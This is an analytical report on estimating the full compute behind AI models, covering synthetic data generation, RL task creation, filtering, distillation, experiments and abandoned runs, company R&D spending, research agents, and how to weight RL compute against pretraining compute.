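If a generator as large as the new model produces a tenth of its training text and no output is discarded, generation adds about 3% to the training compute. Generation accounts for a large share only if the generator is much bigger than the new model, much of its output is filtered out, or most of the dataset is synthetic.

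Microsoft trained phi-4 mostly on synthetic data, which it generated with a large model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that generating the data took about 25% as much compute as pretraining, and calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. Microsoft trained the 14-billion-parameter model on about 10 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP and, by Epoch's estimate, generating the data took about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

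About 5.5 trillion of phi-4's training tokens were synthetic text or rewritten web pages, but only about 580 billion of these were distinct, because Microsoft repeated the material many times. Using the 5.5 trillion to estimate the compute spent generating the data would make the estimate more than nine times too high. For 580 billion tokens, Epoch AI's 25% figure implies a generator with about 180 billion active parameters, if Microsoft kept everything it generated and the prompts were short. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, so the 25% depends on a guess about it.

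### Rephrased and newly written text

Several open projects have published the chip-hours they used for generation. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes FinePhrase, a Hugging Face dataset for which a small model rewrote web pages as tables, maths problems, tutorials and lists of questions. The paper compares the compute used to generate FinePhrase with that used for earlier datasets, including REWIRE and Cosmopedia. For SYNTH, a dataset from the French company Pleias, the table below uses Pleias's own figure from *It's All Training* (2026), which is about 50% higher than the figure in that comparison. The last two columns apply the formula to the output tokens alone and compare the result with the H100's 16-bit peak speed.

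| Dataset | Generator's active parameters | Output tokens | H100-hours | FLOP from the formula | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinePhrase | 1.7 billion | 486 billion | 14,700 | 1.7 × 10^21 | 3% |
| REWIRE | 70 billion | 400 billion | 352,000 | 5.6 × 10^22 | 4% |
| SYNTH | About 12 billion (assumed) | 80 billion | 6,145 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 9% |
| Cosmopedia | About 13 billion | 25 billion | Over 10,000 | 6.5 × 10^20 | Under 2% |

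Counting the source text that the generators process might double these rates. Most would still be far below the 30–50% typical of large training runs, so applying a pretraining rate to generation hours would greatly overestimate the FLOP. *It's All Training* assumes 20% for SYNTH and gets 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP, more than twice the formula's result.

REWIRE took 24 times as many hours as FinePhrase to produce fewer tokens, mostly because its generator was larger. But Niklaus and colleagues found that larger generators rarely made better training data. When models from Google's Gemma 3 family rewrote web text as maths problems, a small model trained on the 1-billion-parameter version's output averaged 15.3 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 14.8 for one trained on the 27-billion-parameter version's output. A 4-billion-parameter generator did help with a more complicated rewriting prompt.

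The largest model they trained on such data had 6.2 billion parameters, so the finding may not hold at the frontier. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a developer used its best model for rephrasing. Producing the trillion tokens in the worked example with FinePhrase's generator would take compute equal to about 0.1% of pretraining instead of 28%.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 is among the recent models that rely on rephrased text, according to *It's All Training*. If Moonshot rephrased a trillion tokens with a generator as large as K2, which uses 32 billion parameters per token, generating the text would take 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Reading the originals might take the same amount. The total would be about 4% of the compute used for the pretraining run in the worked example.

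The share can be much higher for small models, because a dataset takes the same compute to produce whatever the size of the model trained on it. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), data generation took 36% as many chip-hours as pretraining for a model with 400 million parameters, and 24% for one with 1.1 billion. These figures include the RL used to improve the generator.

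SYNTH shows how much this can affect a comparison. Pleias trained three models with about 600 million parameters, identical except for their pretraining data. The model trained on SYNTH scored 16–17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than the two trained on Wikipedia or web documents, even after Pleias fine-tuned those two to answer such questions. Pretraining took 843 H100-hours for the SYNTH model and 941 and 1,015 for the other two.

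But producing SYNTH took another 6,145 hours, which a comparison at equal training compute leaves out. Pleias divides these hours among the four models it trained on the data, which brings the SYNTH model's total to 2,379 hours, about 2.4 times that of the other models in the comparison. If Pleias had trained only one model on SYNTH, its total would be about seven times that of the others.

The final generation run can also be a small part of the total compute. Hugging Face used 12.7 GPU-years, or about 111,000 chip-hours, on experiments to find the FinePhrase recipe, more than seven times the compute it used to generate the dataset. Those experiments belong under development compute.

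### Reasoning traces

Fine-tuning sets are small, so generating their text takes little compute. A generator with as many active parameters as DeepSeek-R1 would need 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP to write the 4.3 billion tokens in R1's fine-tuning set, or 0.01% of V3's pretraining compute. Discarding four attempts for each one kept would raise that to only 0.05%.

Olmo 3 shows that the finished set can be a poor guide to the work behind it. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, the Frontier supercomputer produced data for fine-tuning and preference training. It also tested RL prompts so that the team could discard those the model already solved too often. The 4.9 million hours are for half-chips, because each of Frontier's AMD chips contains two processors that the team counted separately. How large this work looks beside the final training runs for the whole Olmo 3 family depends on the unit:

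| Measure | Data generation | Final training runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 4.87 million on AMD half-chips | 1.49 million on H100s | 3.3 |
| Estimated emissions, tonnes of CO2 equivalent | 675 | 647 | 1.04 |
| FLOP, assuming 5% utilisation for generation and 40% for training | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 0.08 |

The last row assumes a peak 16-bit speed of 1.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each half-chip, about a fifth of an H100's. The utilisation rates are guesses, but the ratio would reach 1 only if utilisation were about 1.6 times as high in generation as in training.

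In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, puts the model's fine-tuning set at 20 billion tokens. Even at 1% utilisation, the hours on Frontier were enough for a generator with 32 billion active parameters to process more than 500 billion tokens, 26 times the size of that set. Some of the difference went to preference data and prompt testing, and some of the generators may have been larger. Lambert also describes a common practice in which a model uses many tokens to check and refine existing data, but few of those tokens end up in the training set. An estimate based on the finished set would miss most of that compute.

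For closed developers, the compute used to generate synthetic data is usually included in a larger total. Denain and Wu list synthetic data generation, experiments and basic research among the uses that made up about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, but they don't give a separate figure for synthetic data. Adding an estimate for synthetic data to such a total would count the same compute twice.

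### Tasks for reinforcement learning

Counting only the tokens kept works badly for RL tasks, because the output is a problem to solve instead of text to imitate, and a short task description may be all that remains after many model calls. For Kimi K2, Moonshot used models to generate whole training environments, including descriptions of tools, tasks that required them and rubrics for grading the results. It's better to estimate the tokens processed per finished task, including those used on failed designs, and multiply by the number of finished tasks.

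Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) give enough detail in *RODS* for a rough estimate. They trained small models to use software tools over several turns of conversation. Their system started with 400 existing tasks, picked those the model being trained solved about half the time, and wrote new ones of similar difficulty. One model planned a sequence of tool calls, which the system ran in a simulated environment. Other models then wrote the user's requests and checked that they made sense.

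Each new task took 9 to 15 model calls, and generating the tasks took 448 GPU-hours, as many as training, which is a higher share than the operation count might suggest. Training used 16 rollouts per task. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token for generation and updates, one pass over a task takes 16 × 8 = 128 FLOP per parameter for each token of rollout length. If every call in the design process handled as many tokens as a rollout, and the generator was as large as the trained model, designing the task would take 18 to 30 FLOP by the same measure, or 14–23% as much. A generator about five times as large would make the two amounts roughly equal. Equal GPU-hours could also reflect idle time, since the system generated tasks while training ran.

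This extra generation may save compute elsewhere. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 56.0% on a tool-use benchmark after training with a pool of about 800 tasks at a time. Another model of the same size scored 56.5% after training on 17,000 examples that its developers had generated in advance.

Cursor similarly created harder tasks while training Composer 2.5, because the model had begun to solve most of the existing ones. It reports using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, but doesn't disclose the number of tasks or the compute used to generate them. If the compute per task stayed the same, generation compute also rose 25-fold, and it may well have risen more, since the tasks were harder. But without a starting figure, the increase could be from 0.01% of RL compute or from 1%.

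### Scoring and filtering

For filtering, the number of tokens read matters more than the number kept. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports that some recent web datasets use model-based filters that remove 90% of the data. To keep 15 trillion tokens, such a filter would have to read 150 trillion. In the worked example, this would take about 1% of pretraining compute with a 100-million-parameter classifier, 10% with a 1-billion-parameter one, and seven times pretraining compute with a 70-billion-parameter model. Developers can avoid running a large model on all the data by having it grade a small sample and training a small classifier to imitate its grades.

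More elaborate scoring takes more compute. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025), a project on reasoning models with under a billion parameters, used about 6,800 GPU-hours to select its data, compared with 38,600 for all stages of training. Most of the 6,800 GPU-hours went to estimating how much each part of the data influenced the model's results.

Heavy filtering also leaves less text for long training runs, which is one reason Nvidia, which developed Nemotron-CC, turned to rephrasing. Niklaus and colleagues report that Nvidia rephrased two trillion tokens. Generating that many tokens would take about 7 × 10^21 FLOP with a generator as small as FinePhrase's, or 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP with one as large as REWIRE's.

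### Output from another company's model

A developer can also pay for another company's model to generate the data, or copy its output without permission. A buyer records an expense but no chip-hours, and the seller records the compute as ordinary customer use, so neither company's training total includes it. Lambert calls this a shortcut to more compute, especially for companies that have money but can't get enough chips. The Olmo 3 team also generated some data this way, using credits on Microsoft's cloud service Azure as well as its time on Frontier.

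Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect output from Claude. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says such output can serve as training text or help create RL tasks. It says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, as a reward model would.

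Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens this way, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. Lambert's range of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange would give 130 to 325 billion tokens for 13 million exchanges. These counts may include prompts, and MiniMax may not have trained on everything it collected.

The missing compute is modest. If Claude used between 100 and 450 billion parameters per token, generating 100 billion tokens took between 2 × 10^22 and 9 × 10^22 FLOP, at most about 3% of the pretraining run in the worked example. At an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens, the tokens would have cost $1 million.

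The output could be much more valuable to the buyer. Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it considers patchy, that training on a stronger model's output can reduce several-fold the compute needed for a given level of ability. Lambert is more sceptical, because output from a strong model sometimes makes the model trained on it worse. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he argues that copied output matters mainly in mid-training and fine-tuning. He expects it to matter less as developers do more RL, where a model has to learn from its own attempts.

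Lambert also expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model. But at 25,000 tokens each, they would total 3.8 billion tokens, nearly as many as in R1's whole fine-tuning set, although the token count doesn't measure how useful the data was.

### Training the generator

Training a generator usually takes far more compute than running it to produce a dataset. Training uses three times as much compute per token as generation, so the ratio of training to generation compute depends on the two token counts and not on the generator's size. A generator pretrained on 15 trillion tokens took 45 times as much compute to train as it needs to write one trillion tokens. If it writes 100 billion, the ratio is 450.

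Outsiders may not know whether a larger model was involved in training a smaller one. Lambert attributes much of the success of an earlier Claude Sonnet model, probably Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to training on output from Anthropic's larger Opus models. But Epoch AI cites Amodei's statement that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Whether to count the generator's training is disputed. Epoch AI and its co-writers at Google DeepMind argue that counting only the new model's own training misses compute that largely determines what the model can learn. Their example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. However, a developer usually trains the generator for its own customers and may use it to teach several models, so adding its full compute to each would count the same compute repeatedly.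 The generator may also have learned from an earlier model, so it is unclear how far back to count. Epoch AI raised the question in its article on GPT-5 without settling it. For comparing two models, the clearest solution is to report the generator's training on a separate line and add it to the total only if the developer trained the generator specifically to teach the new model, as DeepSeek did with V4's specialists.

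## Estimating experiments, ablations and abandoned runs

DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for training V3 excludes "the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". In an ablation, researchers change or remove one part of a model or its training to measure the effect. DeepSeek hasn't disclosed how much compute its experiments took. At three other companies, final training runs made up between a tenth and a quarter of R&D compute spending, according to outside estimates.

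### What the experiments are for

Researchers often can't tell in advance which changes will improve a model. For example, Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of how the company built the small open-weight model SmolLM3, notes that training on scientific papers can make small models worse, even though the papers look like ideal training text. It recommends testing every change before adopting it and changing only one thing at a time. This makes the results easier to interpret but requires many runs.

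Most of these runs are small. In its main test setup, Hugging Face trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took eight H100s about a day and a half, or roughly 290 chip-hours. For SmolLM3's own ablations, it trained the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens instead of the final 11 trillion, which takes 0.9% of the main run's compute.

Testing a good idea usually takes more compute than testing a bad one. In Hugging Face's experience, researchers can safely reject a change that hurts a small model, but they need longer tests before trusting one that helps. Developers also run scaling studies, training models of increasing size to predict how a much larger one will perform. More compute goes to debugging, runs that fail partway and finished models that the developer never releases.

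### Chip-hours for SmolLM3

Hugging Face published the chip-hours behind SmolLM3's pretraining, including the work that didn't end up in the model:

| Work | Chips | Days | Chip-hours | Relative to main run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 384 | 30 | 276,480 | 100% |
| Pretraining ablations | 192 | 15 | 69,120 | 25% |
| Mid-training ablations | 192 | 10 | 46,080 | 17% |
| Restart and debugging | 384, then 192 | 3, then 4 | 46,080 | 17% |
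| Total | | | 437,760 | 158% |

Ablations and debugging together took 58% as many chip-hours as the main run. The team ran over 100 ablations, so each took at most about 1,150 chip-hours on average, or 0.4% of the main run. The 58% uses the 15 days listed for pretraining ablations in the playbook's table, but the playbook's text gives 20. The extra five days on 192 chips would raise the figure to 67%.

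The team restarted training after a trillion tokens. At the main run's average pace, this would take about 25,000 chip-hours, close to the 27,648 that 384 chips provide in three days. The abandoned run therefore probably used about a tenth as much compute as the main one. An analyst who knew only the cluster's size and the project's dates would have counted the abandoned run as part of the final one.

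The 58% figure is probably too low for SmolLM3's whole development because it leaves out post-training experiments. Hugging Face also started from its SmolLM2 recipe and an architecture like that of Meta's Llama models, so it didn't have to repeat the experiments behind them.

The percentage may not apply to larger models either. Moonshot ran some of its ablations for Kimi K2 on a model with 0.5 billion active parameters, compared with K2's 32 billion. If each test used 100 billion tokens, Moonshot could have run a thousand tests with a tenth of K2's pretraining compute. A developer that also tests ideas on nearly full-size models would need far more compute.

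Few other projects have published comparable figures. Experiments took a far larger share of the compute for the synthetic dataset FinePhrase, using more than seven times as much as the final generation run. The time reported for Olmo 3's post-training doesn't separate experiments from final runs.

### Estimating from company accounts

When a company doesn't publish its experiments, its accounts may still show what it spent on R&D compute. Denain and Wu used the documents that MiniMax and Z.ai published before listing their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their method has five steps:

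1. Take a year of R&D compute spending from the company's documents.
2. List the models that the company released in a year-long window starting one quarter later, to allow for the delay between training and release.
3. Estimate the FLOP in each model's final training run, including post-training, and count a shared base model only once.
4. Convert the FLOP into dollars.
5. Divide the cost of the final runs by all R&D compute spending.

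The conversion in the fourth step is:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

DeepSeek-V3 wasn't in Denain and Wu's sample, but its pretraining can be used to test the formula. They assume a price of $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of their price and utilisation ranges, $2.12 and 23%, give 2.65 million chip-hours and $5.6 million. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million hours. The close match is partly luck, because the ends of the two ranges give costs from $2.6 million to $12 million.

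To reflect this uncertainty, Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values. In each repetition, they used the same price and the same utilisation for all of a company's models. They assumed both depend mostly on the market and the period, so an error for one model would affect the others in the same direction. Drawing separate values for each model would have let the errors partly cancel and made the results look more certain.

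For OpenAI, they used an earlier estimate by Epoch AI. The last two columns below follow from their results.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Final runs' share | Cost of final runs | R&D ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | 10.4 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | 8.1 |

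Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to have a higher share, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the error margins are wide.

### How reliable the shares are

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that its final run cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. If the other models' costs are held at their median estimates, MiniMax's share would be about 16% at the low end of that range and 48% at the high end.

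Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, close to those of OpenAI and Z.ai. This is a lower bound for MiniMax's other models, because the calculation excludes Hailuo's final runs but still counts the experiments behind them. Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's 2025 revenue. If it also used 32.7% of the R&D compute, the share for the other models would be about 18%.

OpenAI's total also includes a video model, Sora Turbo, for which Epoch AI used a range of 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, that would cost between $1.4 million and $140 million. The largest item was GPT-4.5, whose cost Epoch AI estimated from the size of the cluster (40,000 to 100,000 H100s), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the price of chip time. The middle of these ranges gives about $390 million, most of the $480 million for all final runs.

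The $5 billion figure for OpenAI's R&D compute also depends partly on an assumption. Press reports, based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute amortised (spread across its accounts) over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research expense $2 billion. Assuming four years instead would make that expense $4 billion, raise the R&D total to $7 billion and lower the final runs' share to about 7%.

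MiniMax's spending figure is uncertain as well. A separate Epoch AI breakdown gives $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, almost the same as Denain and Wu's figure for the twelve months ending in September 2025. Both can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing in the last quarter of 2024. If it spent at its 2025 rate in that quarter, the twelve-month total would be $189 million and the final runs' share would be 17%.

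For Z.ai, the main problem is timing. The same breakdown gives $183 million for the first half of 2025, which leaves only $33 million for the previous half-year. With spending growing that fast, moving the period by a quarter could change the share considerably. Z.ai's figure also covers only computing services from other companies, and including the equipment Z.ai owns would lower the share.

Growth in spending can make final runs look like a smaller share of development cost than they are, even if each expense is counted in the right year. Suppose a company spends $2 on experiments for every $1 it spends on final training a year later, and its spending doubles each year. In a year when it spends $1 million on final runs, it also spends $4 million on experiments for the next year's models, whose final runs will cost $2 million. Final runs are 20% of that year's spending but a third of the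 cost of developing each model.

All these shares measure spending, not FLOP. Denain and Wu note that chips tend to be less busy during research than in final training runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between experiments. If OpenAI's final runs had 30% utilisation and the rest of its R&D had 15%, the final runs would be 18% of R&D FLOP instead of 9.6%. Total R&D FLOP would then be less than six times the FLOP of the final runs, rather than the roughly ten times implied by the spending share.

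### Spending at larger companies

Accounts often give one figure for all compute, including what a company uses to serve customers. The R&D part varies widely between companies, according to Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI and its breakdown for the other three:

| Company and period | R&D compute | Compute for customers | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
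| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Anthropic's figures come from press reports of its projections in December 2025, and Epoch AI calls its estimates for the company somewhat speculative. The figures suggest that final runs were a small part of Anthropic's R&D too. Anthropic's co-founder gave a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP for most of its 2026 releases. Training a model with that much compute would cost about $140 million at 40% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, or 3% of the company's R&D compute spending in 2025. If half of those FLOP were RL at 5% utilisation, the cost would be about $630 million, or 15% of that spending. Anthropic released several models in 2026, but its spending also rose sharply.

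Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, is the kind of document Denain and Wu hoped to use next. It reports $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Applying the 60% R&D share from 2025 gives $5.4 billion. That is probably too high. Revenue in those six months was more than three times that of all of 2025, so serving customers probably used a larger share of the compute.

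Anthropic's compute spending has since grown. Josh You puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone (*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Fourfold annual growth means spending rises by about 41% each quarter, so matching a model to the wrong quarter can introduce an error of that size.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5 if the count covers only final training runs, but more if it includes experiments. Epoch AI bases the comparison that includes experiments on OpenAI's R&D compute spending, which was about $5 billion in 2024 and was projected to reach $9 billion in 2025.

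The two conclusions are compatible because new RL methods reduced the compute needed for a good final run but took many experiments to develop. RL experiments also need more compute on a larger model, which Epoch AI thinks is one reason OpenAI didn't apply the new methods at GPT-4.5's scale. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, and more testing would have taken time and compute that it didn't have.

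The rise from $5 billion to $9 billion overstates the difference in spending between the two models. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so spending later that year can't have contributed to it. GPT-4.5 came out in February, after OpenAI had spent some of its 2025 total. If spending was level within each calendar year, OpenAI spent about $5.7 billion on R&D compute in the twelve months before GPT-4.5 and $7.3 billion, about 30% more, in the twelve months before GPT-5. These two periods overlap by seven months, and both amounts also cover everything else OpenAI was developing.

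Spending understates the growth in computing power when newer chips do more work per dollar. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from 386,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. About half of its compute went to R&D in 2025, compared with 74% of its compute spending in 2024. Applying those shares to the year-end figures gives roughly a threefold rise in R&D capacity, while R&D spending rose only 1.8-fold.

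Development compute therefore probably rose between the two models, as Epoch AI concludes, but nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much. Someone judging the pace of OpenAI's investment by the final-run figures would see a decline, even though the company was expanding its research.

### Dividing experiments among models

A company's R&D total can't be turned into a figure for one model without a rule for dividing up shared experiments. Suppose a company uses 400 units of compute on experiments and releases three models, whose final runs take 80, 15 and 5 units. The total for each model depends on the rule:

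| Model | Final run | Experiments divided in proportion to final runs | Experiments divided equally | All experiments assigned to the first release, the large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 80 | 400 | 213 | 480 |
| Medium | 15 | 75 | 148 | 15 |
| Small | 5 | 25 | 138 | 5 |

Every rule gives the same company total of 500, but the small model's figure ranges from 5 to 138. Dividing in proportion to the final runs is easiest, because it only requires the company's ratio of R&D to final-run compute. But it assumes that large models need the most experiments. Comparing GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 suggests otherwise, since a smaller final run may have depended on more research. The rule also leaves the ratios between a company's models unchanged, so it adds nothing to a comparison of those models.

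Dividing the compute for shared experiments equally among models makes small models look extremely compute-intensive. Assigning it all to the first release understates the compute behind later ones, which benefited from the same experiments. Detailed records would help with tests that researchers ran for a particular model, as Hugging Face did for SmolLM3. They wouldn't settle how to assign the compute for basic research, or for a failed idea that saved several later projects from repeating the mistake.

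Experiments also benefit other companies. Moonshot based Kimi K2's architecture on DeepSeek-V3's, and Cursor built its Composer models on a later Kimi model. Composer 2.5 therefore draws on three companies' experiments, but Cursor's R&D spending would include only its own. A developer that builds on published work can have low development compute without being better at research.

For these reasons, it's usually better to report experiments for the company as a whole. A comparison can give the compute of each model's final run and, on a separate line, each company's spending on R&D compute over a stated period. The two ratios can be very different. In these estimates, OpenAI spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs, but 35 times as much on all R&D compute.

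If a developer has disclosed nothing, the shares in the MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI estimates suggest that its R&D compute spending for a year is roughly 4 to 10 times the cost of that year's final runs. The multiplier for SmolLM3 is only 1.6, but it covers one small model and only part of its development. None of these multipliers is safe to use for a single model.

### AI agents that do research

Developers increasingly use AI agents to write research code and to run and monitor experiments, which adds a kind of development compute that barely existed in 2024. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the median researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day at customer prices. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

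At $2,400 a day each, 1,000 researchers working 250 days a year would account for $600 million a year at list price, more than the estimated cost of all OpenAI's final training runs in 2024. The true total could be higher, because a few heavy users can raise the average well above the median. The cost to OpenAI is lower. If half the list price is profit, as Epoch AI considered plausible for OpenAI's services in 2024, the cost would be $300 million.

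$600 million is still a small part of OpenAI's current compute budget. Epoch AI reports that the company has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. If half of that goes to R&D, as in 2025, $600 million would be 2.4% of R&D compute spending.

Converting the amount into FLOP requires more guesses. At $10 per million tokens, $600 million buys 60 trillion tokens. A model with 100 billion active parameters would use about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to process them, more than V4-Pro's pretraining used. The actual figure may differ greatly, because OpenAI hasn't published its models' sizes and because agents read the same files and instructions repeatedly, which lets developers store and reuse earlier results.

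Any such estimate quickly goes out of date. OpenAI found that median agent use in its research department, measured in output tokens, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, doubling about every five weeks. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports a similar recent pace for the dollar value of researchers' use.

Agents can also increase the compute that goes to experiments. In mid-August 2026, the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025 (Fortune, 2026). An estimate that values agent use at customer prices includes the agents' own reading and writing, but probably not the chips that run the experiments they start. Anthropic's figure for research done by AI is about 12% of its AI R&D compute, much higher than the 2.4% calculated for OpenAI, but it may include the experiments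 as well as the agents.

The spending periods in Denain and Wu's study end by September 2025, before most of this growth. If a company now counts the compute its agents use as R&D, final runs will make up a smaller share of its R&D compute, even if it trains and experiments exactly as before. If it counts that compute as part of serving customers, its R&D total won't include it.

The category an agent's compute belongs in depends on the agent's task. Fixing training software or analysing an experiment counts as development, while writing tasks for a new model's RL counts as synthetic data, even if the same researcher started both jobs.

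## Deciding whether to add the parts with equal weight

The usual way to combine separate estimates of pretraining and RL compute is to add the FLOP, which treats one FLOP of RL as worth one FLOP of pretraining. The sum is a correct count of arithmetic, but it can be a poor guide to what a model can do. The first RL applied to a model has been worth far more per FLOP than further pretraining, and there are good reasons to expect RL's value per FLOP to fall as developers use more of it.

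### The gains from early RL

Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, which is o1 set to reason at length and was probably built on GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard high-school competition problems, the scores were 50% and 95%. Epoch AI thinks that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that using the same compute to continue pretraining would have changed the scores very little.

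DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved even more for its compute. It scored 10% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition at the start of RL and 71% after 8,000 steps. Epoch AI called the gain transformative based on its early estimate of the RL compute. That estimate was about 50 times too high, so the gain per FLOP was larger than Epoch AI thought.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI express such improvements as a compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have had to multiply pretraining compute to reach the same score without the new method. They calculate it in four steps:

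1. Collect the training compute and benchmark scores of one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score at each level of pretraining compute.
3. Find the point where the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Divide that compute by the training compute of the base model.

The result is about 9 for o1-high on GPQA Diamond. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, results range from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

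The result depends heavily on the slope of the curve. If the curve is a simple logistic from 0% to 100%, a gain of 9 implies that 10% more pretraining would have raised GPT-4o's GPQA score by about 1.4 points, while o1-high gained 29. This fits Epoch AI's claim about continued pretraining. But if the curve were a quarter less steep, the same 29 points would imply a gain of about 19, and if it were a quarter steeper, about 6.

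A compute-equivalent gain can be turned into a weight for RL compute. If RL uses a share *s* of pretraining compute and the gain is *g*, then on average

weight of one RL FLOP = (*g* − 1) / *s*.

A gain of 10 gives a weight of 90 if the RL share is 10%, and 900 if the share is 1%. The weight is therefore uncertain by the same factor as the RL share.

The base model is often a guess too. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, in which case part of the apparent gain from reasoning came from better pretraining. Ho and Berg assumed Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. They had too few data points to fit a curve for the Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok families, so they couldn't apply the method to them. That rules out many of the open-weight models that people most want to compare with closed ones.

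The weight for RL also depends on the benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on a mock version of AIME as on GPQA Diamond. On about 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked, reasoning models did no better than their counterparts, so RL would get a weight of zero or less. For instance, reasoning helped very little with guessing where a photograph was taken or with writing fiction. Most benchmarks consist of tasks whose answers are easy to check. RL suits such tasks, so an average over benchmarks probably overstates RL's value for other work.

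### Gains from longer answers

Reasoning models also write much longer answers, so some of the gain comes from compute used to generate answers rather than to train the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produces 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking turned on. Ho and Berg attribute roughly half of its gain to training and half to the extra thinking. Because the two effects multiply, splitting a tenfold gain evenly leaves a factor of about 3.2 for training. At an RL share of 10%, this lowers the weight on RL compute from 90 to 22.

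Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), thinks this still overstates the gain from training, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers are about twice as long as its predecessor's even without extended thinking. He fitted a line to the newer model's scores at different answer lengths, then measured how far the older model's score fell below that line at its own answer length. That distance is the gain from RL at a fixed number of tokens.

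| Benchmark | Gain at the same length, in points | Further gain from longer answers, in points | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

For someone comparing training compute, the larger part of this split, the gain from longer answers, is also partly due to RL. Ord agrees that RL taught the model to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long, which the base model may not have been able to do. But longer answers use more compute every time someone runs the model, so a comparison should give the number of tokens each model was allowed.

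Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord that this cost falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at about a third of the cost. The reply also points out that RL lets models do some tasks they couldn't do before with any number of tokens.

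Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes a different objection. A model may use more tokens because it is doing a bigger job, which would also take a person longer, rather than because it needs more tokens for the same job. Only an increase in tokens for the same job makes AI more expensive relative to human work. Redwood's charts use invented data, so they don't show how much of the increase came from each cause.

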